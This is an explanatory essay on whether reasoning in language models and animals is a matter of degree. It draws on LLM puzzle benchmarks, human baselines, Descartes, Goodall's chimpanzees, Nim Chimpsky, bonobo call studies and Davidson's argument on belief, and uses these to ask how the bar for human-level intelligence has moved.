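# Is machine reasoning a matter of degree? The dispute, and how the bar for human-level intelligence has moved

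## What it means for reasoning to be a matter of degree

Reasoning is the ability to move from what one knows to something that follows from it. Philosophers since Aristotle have treated it as distinctively human, and since the 1950s researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines that have it. People disagree about whether they have succeeded, and also about whether reasoning is something a machine either has or lacks, or a matter of degree, like height.

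More than once, people have proposed a criterion for human intelligence, seen an animal or a machine meet it, and then revised the criterion. Critics call this moving the goalposts, meaning that the criterion was changed only because something met it. They are sometimes right, but in other cases the old test never measured what people thought it did.

The current argument is mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is an LLM with extra training to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

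### One puzzle, two readings

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some ingenuity. Every meeting changes the gap between any two colour counts by zero or three. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the counts of the other two colours must both be zero, so the gap between them must also be zero. But the gaps at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of three.

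Now change the 13 to 15. The purple and yellow chameleons pair off, and everyone is maroon.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) assembled 97 well-known puzzles and made a trivial version of each with the smallest edit they could. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the originals and 62.9% of the trivial versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%. These figures are for 2025 models and do not carry over to later ones, but the disagreement they provoke continues.

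One interpretation is that the models do not reason, which is roughly what Malek and colleagues conclude. They write that LLMs "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning". Another is that a system which gets most of the easy versions right is reasoning imperfectly, and that the famous wording throws it off. The same experiment gives some support to this second interpretation. For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers wrote a third version that kept the easy logic but changed the story (football fans instead of chameleons). Every model did better on this version than on the trivial version in the old wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. On those 64 puzzles, o3 also did slightly better on the trivial versions (75%) than on the originals (73%).

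Both readers can accept every one of these scores. They part ways over what the word "reason" requires.

### By result and by process

Reasoning by result means reaching conclusions that follow from what is given. Bhatia (2026) applies a similar standard in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*. He trains a tiny language model on the sliding-tile 15 puzzle, writing each solution as a sentence in which the words are moves. He says one could argue that the model has learned to solve the puzzle if it can solve any scramble he gives it.

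Reasoning by process means reaching those conclusions through the right kind of steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search. A system takes an input $x$, computes a first state $s_1 = f_1(x)$, then $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$, and so on, and halts at the first step $k$ for which a test $H(x, s_k)$ returns 1. Unlike a fixed recipe, which can also have many steps, a search uses its intermediate states to determine which step comes next and when to stop, so the system can do more work on a harder problem. The paper contrasts this with memorization, which reproduces a text the system has seen before, and with what it calls comprehension, which relies on association. For example, one benchmark item says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a system can answer it just by linking that phrase to "populated areas", one of the options.

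The verdict on an actual answer depends on which definition of reasoning is used. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the easy chameleon puzzle, arguing that the obstacle from the original proof no longer applied. But that doesn't show that the chameleons can reach a single colour, since something else might prevent it, and o1 never mentioned the obvious pairing. It passes if judged by its result, but if judged by its process it fails or perhaps earns part marks. Giving part marks already treats reasoning as a matter of degree.

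Defining reasoning by results makes it easy to check, but a system can produce correct answers from memory. Defining it by steps is closer to what people care about, but a chain of thought may not be the computation that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want to check separately that the chain is faithful, meaning that altering a step that matters alters the answer, and that it is valid, meaning that each step is sound. Neither definition settles whether reasoning is a matter of degree. Results come in percentages, so grading them seems natural. A search can also go further or less far, and contain more or fewer bad steps, even though whether a system searched sounds like a yes-or-no question.

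Many researchers hold a firm opinion on whether machines reason without having settled on a definition of reasoning. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 83% counted reasoning as part of what they mean by intelligence, and 59% said the LLM-based systems of the time lacked it. The survey described reasoning as "logical inference", which fits either definition, and respondents could mark it only as lacking or not. Some objected in the comment boxes that intelligence is a spectrum.

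### The ability, the score and the label

"Reasoning comes in degrees" can be a claim about the ability, the test score, or a label such as "human-level". People switch between these claims, but any of them can be true without the others. Height is graded, but a fairground ride's 140 cm height requirement turns it into pass or fail, even though a child doesn't change in kind at that height. Knowing a rule may be all or nothing, but test scores can still vary. Someone who knows the rule can score 90% because of careless mistakes, and someone who guesses will average 25% on a test with four options per question.

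In one task, Malek and colleagues asked models to pick which of four assignments of values makes a logical formula true. With 16 distinct propositions, o1 scored 100% on formulas four levels deep, 73% at eight levels and 35% at twelve, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers regard the longer problems as more tedious rather than more difficult, and attribute part of the decline to the accumulation of small errors. A system's score can fall sharply on longer problems even if its reliability at each step stays the same. For example, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps about 37% of the time.

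Neither a graded score nor a cut-off for applying a label shows whether the ability itself comes in degrees. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, call it a misconception to treat cognition as binary, but that claim is about the ability itself and needs evidence of that kind.

### Thresholds, kinds and dimensions

A property that comes in degrees can still have clear cases. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. Likewise, the lack of a sharp line around reasoning is no reason to conclude that everything reasons or that nothing does.

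A scale can also contain a real threshold. Water warms gradually but boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure, whereas a fairground ride's 140 cm height limit is just a number somebody chose. Reasoning could be a matter of degree and still have a real threshold, and only measurement can show whether it does.

To call a difference one of kind is to make a stronger claim, that no increase along the shared scale would remove it. LLMs offer a plausible example. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one), the network performs a fixed number of operations in sequence. A bigger network performs more of them, but the number is still fixed, and theorists do not expect such a network to carry out, in one pass, searches that must get longer as the problem grows. However, a model can also write steps down and read them back. In the idealized analysis that Nwadike and colleagues cite, a model that does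 this can simulate any computation of a given length if it is allowed enough steps. The analysis does not show how well actual models use those steps.

Reasoning may also have several dimensions. On the 64 puzzles above, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 beat o3 on the originals, 80% to 73%, but lost to it on the trivial versions, 67% to 75%. These margins amount to only a handful of puzzles, but even if they are real, which model reasons better depends on how much weight each kind of puzzle gets. Højer and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the view that intelligence lies on a spectrum, and the primatologist Frans de Waal for the view that different kinds of cognition need not form a hierarchy. The two views are compatible if there are many spectra.

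Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* recounts that AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a few months later leading chatbots told a man to walk to the repair shop where he needed to take his car. Karpathy also thinks people talk past each other because they have used different products. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he contrasts people who tried a free chatbot and laughed at its mistakes with people who use the strongest models for professional programming.

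This unevenness also means that a model can fail easier problems and solve harder ones. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-5's results on logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty, with five instances at each. On Tents, GPT-5 solved every instance at the first three levels and none at the hardest. On Solo, it solved all the trivial instances, none of the easy ones, all the normal ones and four of the five hard ones. It wrote about 800 tokens on average for the easy instances and 7,250 for the normal ones, so it may have failed the easy ones only because it stopped too soon.

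Jagged abilities can still follow a pattern. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the 193 puzzles that nine models attempted, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 had failed. Some puzzles are hard for both, as one would expect if part of the ability lies along a common scale. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans. That is compatible with the view that models reason to some degree, in their own way.

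### Competence and performance

What a system does in a given test (its performance) can differ greatly from what it is able to do (its competence). The question about the car is an example. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put this question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of several conditions. The model was right 0% of the time with a bare prompt, and 85% of the time with instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result first. Further details about the user and the car raised that to 95%, and a prompt that combined all the layers under test reached 100%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), used the newer Sonnet 4.6. With the same instructions alone,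 the model was right 100 times out of 100. When the instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, it was right 0% and 30% of the time.

Defenders of the models say the models already had the competence they seemed to lack. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with 1,145 questions that each hide an impossible premise behind distracting numbers. The best of twelve models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them, though the rate is a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers selected questions that made a strong model fail. When asked again without the misleading framing, the models could often supply the fact they had ignored, and the paper calls the problem one of "elicitation, not competence".

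That verdict is too generous if reasoning is a process, because a large part of reasoning is applying a known fact at the right moment. In the cases where one model, GLM-5.1, recognized the trap, it still went along with the impossible task 86.2% of the time. The distinction also lets defenders blame any failure on the test and sceptics attribute any success to memory. A claim of hidden competence is useful only when it leads to a prediction, for example that a specified change to the prompt will produce the right answer on new questions.

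### Which humans

A human baseline is the human result that researchers compare a machine's score to. "Human-level" can mean the level of the average person, a trained professional, the best person alive, or a panel whose members pool their answers.

Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* used a polling platform to put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly said drive. GPT-5 got it right seven times out of ten, so Opper, a software company, concluded that it was about as reliable as the average human. But GPT-5's score comes from a single system answering ten times, while the human score comes from thousands of people answering once each, most of whom would presumably give the same answer if asked again. If those 10,000 people had decided by majority vote, the human baseline would be 100%.

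Pooling results from several solvers raises a baseline even though no individual solver gets better. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Opus 5.5 alone solved 72% of the 193 shared puzzles, but counting a puzzle as solved if any of the nine models solved it gives 91.2%. A "best human" baseline has a similar problem over a broad set of tasks. Nobody is best at everything, so the baseline combines the results of different people, each the best at some of the tasks.

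Announcements mix these yardsticks. Malek and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of o1, which in one sentence places the model in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, among the top 500 American students in a mathematics qualifier, and above PhD-level accuracy on science questions. Contest programmers, gifted teenagers and scientists are three different populations, and none of them represents the average adult. Research papers mix yardsticks too. Keller and Eisenmann review studies of whether GPT-4 can track other people's beliefs, which used different tests and compared the model with different groups of people. One study matched it with six-year-olds, another put it about ten percentage points below human performance, and a third put it above human level at understanding irony.

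### Three questions for every case

The following checklist is a working tool and not an established method.

1. **Did anyone state the bar before something met it?** A criterion that appears only after the success deserves suspicion, although it may still be a good one.
2. **Does the reason for changing the bar hold whoever met it?** "The answers were in circulation beforehand" counts against a student as much as against a machine. "It was only a machine" does not, and a revision that rests on it is an instance of the AI effect, the claimed tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.
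3. **Do ordinary humans meet the new bar?** If most people fail it, it cannot mark the line between reasoning and its absence, unless its defenders are ready to say that most people do not reason.

The results for the chameleons are mixed. The trivial versions came after models had mastered the famous puzzles, so they fail the first question. They pass the second because a person who had memorized the published solution would face the same doubt. On the third, Malek and colleagues intended the answers to be obvious by common sense, but that shouldn't be taken for granted, since more than a quarter of people in the car-wash poll chose to walk. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) did check, using questions that look like famous riddles but need only a literal reading, such as how a cowboy can arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday. Human adults did better than the models on these questions.

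## Toolmaking and language as marks of the human

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a human being from a machine built to look and act like one. He thought people could detect a mechanical human but not a mechanical ape, because he believed real apes already worked like machines.

Descartes proposed two tests for telling a machine from a human. The first is conversation. He thought a machine might utter fitting words, such as a cry of pain when someone touches it in a certain place, but could not arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people say to it, which even the dullest person can do. Alan Turing's conversational test of 1950 is similar. Descartes's second test is versatility. In his view, a machine may do many things better than any of us, but it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each kind of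 action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion. Life presents too many occasions for a machine to have a part for each, so it will eventually fail at something.

Descartes applied both tests to animals as well. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but do not show that they understand them, while people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs. He concluded that animals lack reason, not the organs for speaking.

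### Why failing meant having no reason at all

Descartes gave two arguments against the view that animals have reason, only less of it than humans. The first is that speaking takes very little reason, and individuals of every species vary in ability. If apes had a smaller amount of what humans have, the best ape should talk at least as well as the dullest child, and no ape does. The second is that animals do some tasks better than we do and fail at others. If their skill came from reason, they would have more of it than we do and would surpass us at everything. He concluded that the skill must come from built-in mechanism, just as a clock made of wheels keeps better time than a person.

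The argument about the best ape works only if the ranges of animal and human reason would have to overlap, but two ranges on the same scale can be entirely separate. The tallest mouse, for example, is shorter than the shortest person. And if speech requires a good deal of reason, an animal could have some reason and still be unable to speak.

The argument from uneven skill assumes that reason is a single all-purpose ability. If it is several abilities, we should expect unevenness. Descartes would presumably have taken a language model's advice to walk to the car wash as proof that it works mechanically, without reason, but plenty of people give the same advice, so one such mistake can't show that something is a machine. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* disputes the usual reading, on which Descartes's tests detect reason. The article points out that this reading leaves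 him open to the charge that he badly underestimated what machines can imitate.

Descartes conflated the claim that language and versatility set humans apart with the claim that they are evidence of reason. If an animal showed both abilities, the first claim would be false, but the second could still be true.

### The toolmaker

By the middle of the twentieth century, toolmaking was widely seen as a mark of the human. In the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a woman changed the definition of man* (2016), the primatologist Jane Goodall recalls learning from her schooldays onwards that the best definition of a human being was "man the tool-maker". Washington State University's *Meeting the Chimps* recounts that in October 1960, at Gombe in Tanzania, she saw two chimpanzees strip the leaves off twigs and use the twigs to fish termites out of a nest. By stripping the twigs first, the chimpanzees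 were making tools as well as using them, and the definition had treated toolmaking as distinctively human.

Her mentor, the anthropologist Louis Leakey, replied, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans." The wording varies between accounts. An essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes him as saying only that, if the finding held, "we should by definition have to accept the chimpanzee as Man". The argument in both versions is that if humans are by definition the animals that make tools, and chimpanzees make tools, then either chimpanzees are human or one of the definitions is wrong.

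People changed the definition of man rather than counting chimpanzees as human or narrowing the word "tool" to exclude their twigs. Biologists now say that elephants, dolphins, crabs and many birds use tools too, though a report from 1960 listed only one bird species, the woodpecker finch, as a tool user.

No agreed test replaced toolmaking, but some later writers made finer distinctions. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe chimpanzees that improve a tool in several steps, sometimes before using it, and crows that make hooked tools. They accept this as technology, but add that animals seem to develop it only by gradual trial and error, while human inventions often come from a sudden realization. They conclude that complex language is the only essential ingredient of human intelligence that other animals lack. They do not use sudden realization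 as a test of being human, and it would be a poor one, because few people ever invent anything that way.

The bar had also moved before Goodall, in the other direction. Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind, and he and his contemporaries readily accepted that apes use tools. According to the Asterisk essay, the idea later fell out of favour. Naturalists had told too many stories, including one about scorpions attempting suicide, and behaviourist psychologists responded by refusing to discuss animal minds at all. Their complaint about loose anecdotes was fair, but it also made sound observations harder to get accepted. Poor experiments added to the doubt. Gibbons ignored tools that researchers laid on the ground, and seemed unable to use them until someone hung the tools from a branch, where a gibbon's hands work well.

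People had named toolmaking as the mark of the human well before anyone saw a chimpanzee make a tool. The 1960 observation showed that toolmaking was not unique to humans, and any other trait found in another species would fail as a criterion for the same reason. But toolmaking was as good a sign of intelligence after 1960 as before. Someone who admires the foresight behind a prehistoric hand axe but dismisses a twig that a chimpanzee has stripped for use as a tool needs a better reason than the maker's species. One reason could be that a hand axe is much harder to make, but that is a difference in how much skill the work takes.

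### Apes that sign

Early attempts to teach chimpanzees to speak had failed, perhaps only because apes cannot articulate the sounds, so researchers switched to visual languages. Allen and Beatrice Gardner taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Washoe. David Premack taught another, Sarah, to use plastic chips that stood for words, and Duane Rumbaugh's group taught Lana an artificial language called Yerkish. Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla Koko had learned more than 400 signs, and declared that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man".

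The psychologist Herbert Terrace ran a project with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) made sentences, rather than vocabulary, the test of language. An animal might produce several signs that each suit the situation without relating them to one another, whereas the signs in a sentence combine by rule to express something.

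Nim lived with human carers from the age of two weeks, and they signed to him and to each other. By September 1977 he had learned 125 signs. Between his 18th and 35th months his teachers logged 19,203 combinations, of 5,235 types. The order of the signs looked regular. Nim put the verb before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after 158 times. He signed "tickle me" 316 times and "me tickle" 20 times.

If he merely had a habit of putting some signs first and others last, multiplying how often one kind of sign came first by how often another came second should predict how often he produced that pair. The predicted and actual frequencies were almost uncorrelated (0.0036). Up to this point the evidence favoured some kind of rule.

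The researchers then examined the length of Nim's utterances. His most frequent two-sign combination was "play me", and his most frequent three-sign combination was "play me Nim", which added no new information. Children's utterances become more complex as they grow longer. Nim's average stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs for 19 months, while his vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125. His longest utterance had 16 signs but only repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you".

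Three and a half hours of videotape further weakened the claim that Nim had learned language. In 39% of the utterances that directly followed a teacher's, Nim repeated all or part of what the teacher had signed and added nothing. These repetitions made up about 34% of all his utterances on the tapes, compared with 18% for children at a similar stage and 2% for more advanced children. He built on the teacher's signs in 7% of his utterances, while the children built on an adult's words in 21% of theirs. He also signed at the same time as his teacher in 71% of the utterances examined, mostly because he had interrupted. Children rarely do this. Neither Nim's teachers nor visitors fluent in sign language had noticed how much he depended on prompts. Terrace told Columbia Magazine that everyone had been too busy watching the chimpanzee to watch the teacher.

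Films of other apes showed the same pattern. In one film, all 35 of Washoe's multi-sign sequences followed a similar sign or a prompt from her teacher. In a famous episode, someone asked Washoe "what that?" in front of a swan, and she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or named the water and then the bird.

Nim was a single animal taught by 60 temporary volunteers, so the study cannot show what an ape would do with better teaching. It does show that the existing evidence that apes could form sentences was weak, for a reason that applies to children too. Terrace and colleagues say that children's first word strings, on their own, would not prove a grasp of grammar either. Descartes had already asked for words in varied arrangements, and had ruled out parrots, so the researchers did not invent their standard to defeat Washoe.

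In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace later made the stronger claim that chimpanzees cannot even learn words, because they use signs only to demand rewards and never to name things. This raises the bar for what counts as a word, since the 1979 article had accepted that apes learn vocabularies. But the reason was not new, because the article had already said that Nim's signs mostly served to obtain rewards.

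### From grammar to recursion

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed a narrower mark. They separated language in a broad sense, which includes the senses, movements and concepts that speech relies on, from a narrow core. They hypothesized that this core consists only of recursion and is the only part of the language faculty unique to humans.

A rule is recursive if it can apply to its own output. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, gives the example of "great". Putting it before "grandmother" produces a phrase of the same type, so "great" can be added again, without limit. Nobody can have memorized infinitely many phrases, so anyone who understands a new one must be using a rule.

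Recursion looks like a binary property, because a rule either can apply to its own output or cannot. But people's use of it is limited. "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, yet most readers cannot follow it. Linguists attribute this to limited memory, not a lack of competence. The same explanation should be considered when an ape fails a grammar test.

Apes seem capable of some parts of language. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people, could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", but *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) cites evidence that he struggled with phrases nested inside phrases. In *Non-adjacent dependency processing (or lack thereof) in bonobos* (2025), researchers played captive bonobos sequences in which one sound predicted a later one across a gap, as "either" predicts "or". The bonobos showed no sign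 of noticing when a sequence broke the pattern. But they didn't react to broken patterns of neighbouring sounds either, so the experiment may not have captured their attention.

### How wild bonobos combine calls

Compositionality is a more basic property than recursion. It means that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and on how they combine. *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality* (Berthet, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In trivial compositionality, the meanings add up, so a "blond dancer" is blond and is a dancer. In nontrivial compositionality, one part modifies the other, as in "bad dancer", where the person may be bad only at dancing. Earlier studies had suggested that animals lack the nontrivial form.

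Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, reported that wild bonobos show compositionality, in which the meaning of a combination derives from the meanings of its parts. They coded 735 observations of calls from 30 animals for 336 features of the circumstances, such as what the caller was doing and how others responded. In 170 of the observations, two calls came within two seconds of each other. The researchers used a statistical method to map the calls, placing those from similar circumstances close together, and compared the position of each combination with the positions of its parts. On their interpretation, a high hoot means "pay attention to me" and a low hoot "I am excited", but the two together signal distress. They classified four of 19 combinations as compositional, three of them nontrivially. In the University of Zurich's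 *Bonobos combine calls*, Townsend infers that our ancestors were already using compositionality at least 7 million years ago.

Klinedinst is unconvinced because the study identifies no general rule that works across the combinations, so bonobos may have learned or inherited each one as a unit. People could in principle store "bad dancer" that way too, but they also understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it. Researchers tested whether Japanese tits, small songbirds, could likewise understand a new combination. The birds combine an alert call with a recruitment call to gather others against a predator. When researchers replaced the second call with the equivalent from another species, the willow tit, the birds responded much as before. But some European tits respond to the mobbing calls of American chickadees they have never lived near, so the response may be innate. Klinedinst suggests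 repeating the experiment on Japanese tits that have never lived alongside willow tits.

In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) criticize the statistics. They replaced every feature in the bonobo data with a coin flip, so that the calls carried no information, and ran the published analysis on 10,000 such datasets. The analysis should have found a significant result about 5% of the time, but it found at least one in 34.5% of runs, and in 84.3% when they kept the gaps from the original data. They also shuffled the labels on the real calls, and about 26% of the shuffles separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did.

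This seriously weakens the 2025 claim, particularly as each combination rests on only 5 to 18 observations. It does not show that bonobos lack compositionality, because the shuffling test pools 26 call types and could miss a real effect in three of them. As with Nim, the objection is to the method and would apply to any species.

### Better descriptions of what?

Defenders of the later criteria say that syntax and recursion distinguish humans from other animals better than toolmaking did. This is reasonable as a claim about differences between species, since chimpanzees make tools and nobody has shown that an ape can build new sentences by rule. The narrower criteria also give researchers something specific to look for, such as a correct response to a combination the animal has never heard.

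However, anyone who keeps removing from the definition whatever animals turn out to do will be left with something only humans do, however trivial. Treating what remains as a mark of reason requires a separate argument that reasoning depends on it. Recursion alone does not show reason, because two rules are enough to produce "great great grandmother" and every longer phrase of the kind, and a very simple computer program can follow them without understanding what a grandmother is.

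Descartes's demand for apt replies is harder to meet and closer to what people mean by understanding. Pothos and Widdows judge that most chatbots now have roughly human competence in language, but say it is unclear how much they understand. Descartes wrote his test for machines before he applied it to animals, so anyone who still uses it to deny that apes have reason has to apply it to chatbots too.

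## Whether chimpanzees reason or only learn associations

Nim's failure to build sentences is weak evidence about whether chimpanzees can think, unless thinking requires language. Much of the argument about animal reasoning is between two explanations of the same behaviour. The animal may have learned an association between things that occurred together, such as a rattle and food, or it may have drawn a conclusion from several pieces of information.

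In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin claimed that animal minds differ from ours only in degree. He called the difference "enormous", though people sometimes take his claim to mean that he thought it was small. The psychologist Derek Penn, who quotes him in *why are we so odd* (2011), also quotes him saying that the difference would remain "immense" even if someone improved an ape as much as breeding has improved the dog over the wolf.

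### Can anything without language have a belief?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson defended the opposite view in "Rational Animals" (1982). He discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's story about a dog that chases a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, runs on to the oak and scratches at the trunk. Malcolm argues that the dog plainly thinks the cat went up the oak.

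Davidson objects that nobody can say what exactly the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and nothing the dog does shows whether it thinks of the thing as an oak, as the oldest tree or as a tree at all. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many other beliefs about trees. His main argument is more general:

1. To have any thought that something is the case, or any hope or desire that it should be, a creature must have beliefs.
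2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.
4. Animals do not have language, in the sense of speaking and interpreting the speech of others.
5. So animals have no beliefs, hopes, desires or thoughts of this kind.

Davidson supports the second step with an example about surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised because I notice that my belief was false, which is a thought about a belief. For the third step, he argues that creatures learn the difference between what they think and how things are by communicating with others about the same objects. Descartes had treated speech as evidence of reason, but Davidson holds that thought requires language. His conclusion is also binary, since in his view a dog without the concept of belief has no beliefs at all.

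Critics usually deny the second step, because a creature can be wrong about where the cat is, and act on the mistake, without any idea of what a mistake is. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that no single meaning of "concept of belief" makes the whole argument work. If it means understanding that someone can believe something false, which psychologists test in children, then the second step fails, because young children have beliefs before they pass the test. If it means only some grasp of a world independent of oneself, then the third step fails, because a creature could have that grasp without language.

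Roskies also points out that Davidson would credit a silent person with beliefs based on what the person does, so Davidson needs a reason for refusing to do the same for a dog. Even if language is the best evidence of belief, other evidence can count. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes.

A weaker claim is that language greatly improves thinking but isn't necessary for it. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, finds support for this in AI, where only systems trained extensively on language have been good at reasoning across many subjects. He thinks the reason is that language compresses information. Text leaves out most of the detail that makes prediction hard, so *War and Peace* takes up only about 3 megabytes, hardly more than thirty seconds of a poor-quality video call. He leaves open how far language shapes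 human abilities. If he is right and the lesson carries over to animals, chimpanzees reason worse because they lack language, which is compatible with Darwin's view.

### Same, different and how different

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, use experiments rather than the concept of belief to argue that humans and other animals differ in kind. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one shape looking like another. In their view, only humans can also compare relations when the things involved look nothing alike. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

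Some experiments seemed to show that animals understand "same" and "different". In relational matching, an animal that sees the pair AA must choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF must choose GH over JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have passed versions of this task. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by estimating how varied each display is and choosing the one about as varied as the first.

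Entropy measures variety. If a share $p_i$ of the items in a display is of kind $i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have 4. With only two icons, an identical pair still has an entropy of 0, but a different pair has only 1, which is harder to tell from 0. A subject that relies on variety should therefore do worse with small displays, but only when the right answer is "different".

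Researchers tested whether two baboons and two people relied on variety to judge icons "same" or "different." When the sample shrank from sixteen icons to two, the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as before on the "same" trials. The people's performance did not change significantly. This is good evidence that those two baboons were judging variety. Variety also affects human answers, so the contrast between the species is not absolute, but most people distinguish sharply between no variety and any variety.

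Penn and colleagues describe their thesis as a "discontinuity in the degree" to which minds approximate a physical symbol system, which stores symbols and manipulates them by rules. That sounds like a large gap on a shared scale, and the baboon experiment does not show that the gap is anything more.

The journal published replies alongside the article. A blog post, *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), describes them as mainly hostile and says several cited flexible behaviour in dolphins and birds. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of our closest relatives. If everyone between 150 and 170 cm tall disappeared, the remaining people would fall into two groups, but height would still be a matter of degree. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) notes that nobody yet knows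 which early experiences lead to relational thought in humans, and suggests that animals might develop more of it given the same experiences. This is a fair concern about the baboons, since the people they were compared with had spent a lifetime sorting things into same and different.

### Morgan's canon and a horse that answered questions

The explanation by variety appeals to many psychologists because it requires less of the baboon. They are following Morgan's canon, the rule that nobody should credit an animal with a higher psychological process if a lower one fairly explains what it did (Buckner quotes the 1903 wording in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*). In practice the lower processes are reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning.

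The standard example is Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers by tapping a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave in 2025. Observers first suspected a hoax, but Hans answered correctly even when his trainer was away, and investigators in an official 1904 study declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been using a slight change in the questioner's expression as his cue to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress this change in his own face even when he tried.

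Pfungst's explanation won because it predicted when Hans would fail, not because it was simpler. Reading the face of someone who is trying to keep it still is an impressive skill, and not obviously "lower" than counting to five. Morgan's canon gives researchers a starting assumption, but they still need an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results.

The canon guards against crediting animals with abilities they lack, but it doesn't stop researchers from missing an ability that an animal has. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give an example in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*. Dogs did badly on a test of whether they could keep track of a reward moved out of sight inside a container, so researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and other kinds of tests now suggest that dogs do keep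 track of hidden objects.

### How a record of rewards can look like logic

Transitive inference is the step from "Ann is taller than Bea" and "Bea is taller than Cath" to "Ann is taller than Cath". To test an animal for it without words, researchers show it two shapes at a time and give it food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. Then they show it B and D together for the first time. B and D were each the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another, so a preference for B looks like an inference from B over C and C over D. A preference for A over E would not be evidence of inference, because choosing A has always brought food and choosing E never has.

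A simple model of learning can predict the same preference. Suppose the animal keeps a value $V$ for each shape, and after choosing a shape changes that shape's value to $V + \alpha(r - V)$, where $r$ is 1 if it got food and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a small fraction. Each value then follows the share of recent choices of that shape that brought food. These shares can differ between B and D because they depend on the animal's mistakes.

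Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 100 trials with each pair the animal gets AB right 95 times, BC 85 times, CD 80 times and DE 90 times. It chooses B 90 times, correctly over C 85 times and wrongly over A 5 times, so 94% of its B choices are rewarded. It chooses D 110 times, correctly over E 90 times and wrongly over C 20 times, so 82% of its D choices are rewarded. B has the better record because A is such an easy choice that the animal rarely chooses B by mistake. An animal that simply prefers the shape with the better record will choose B over D.

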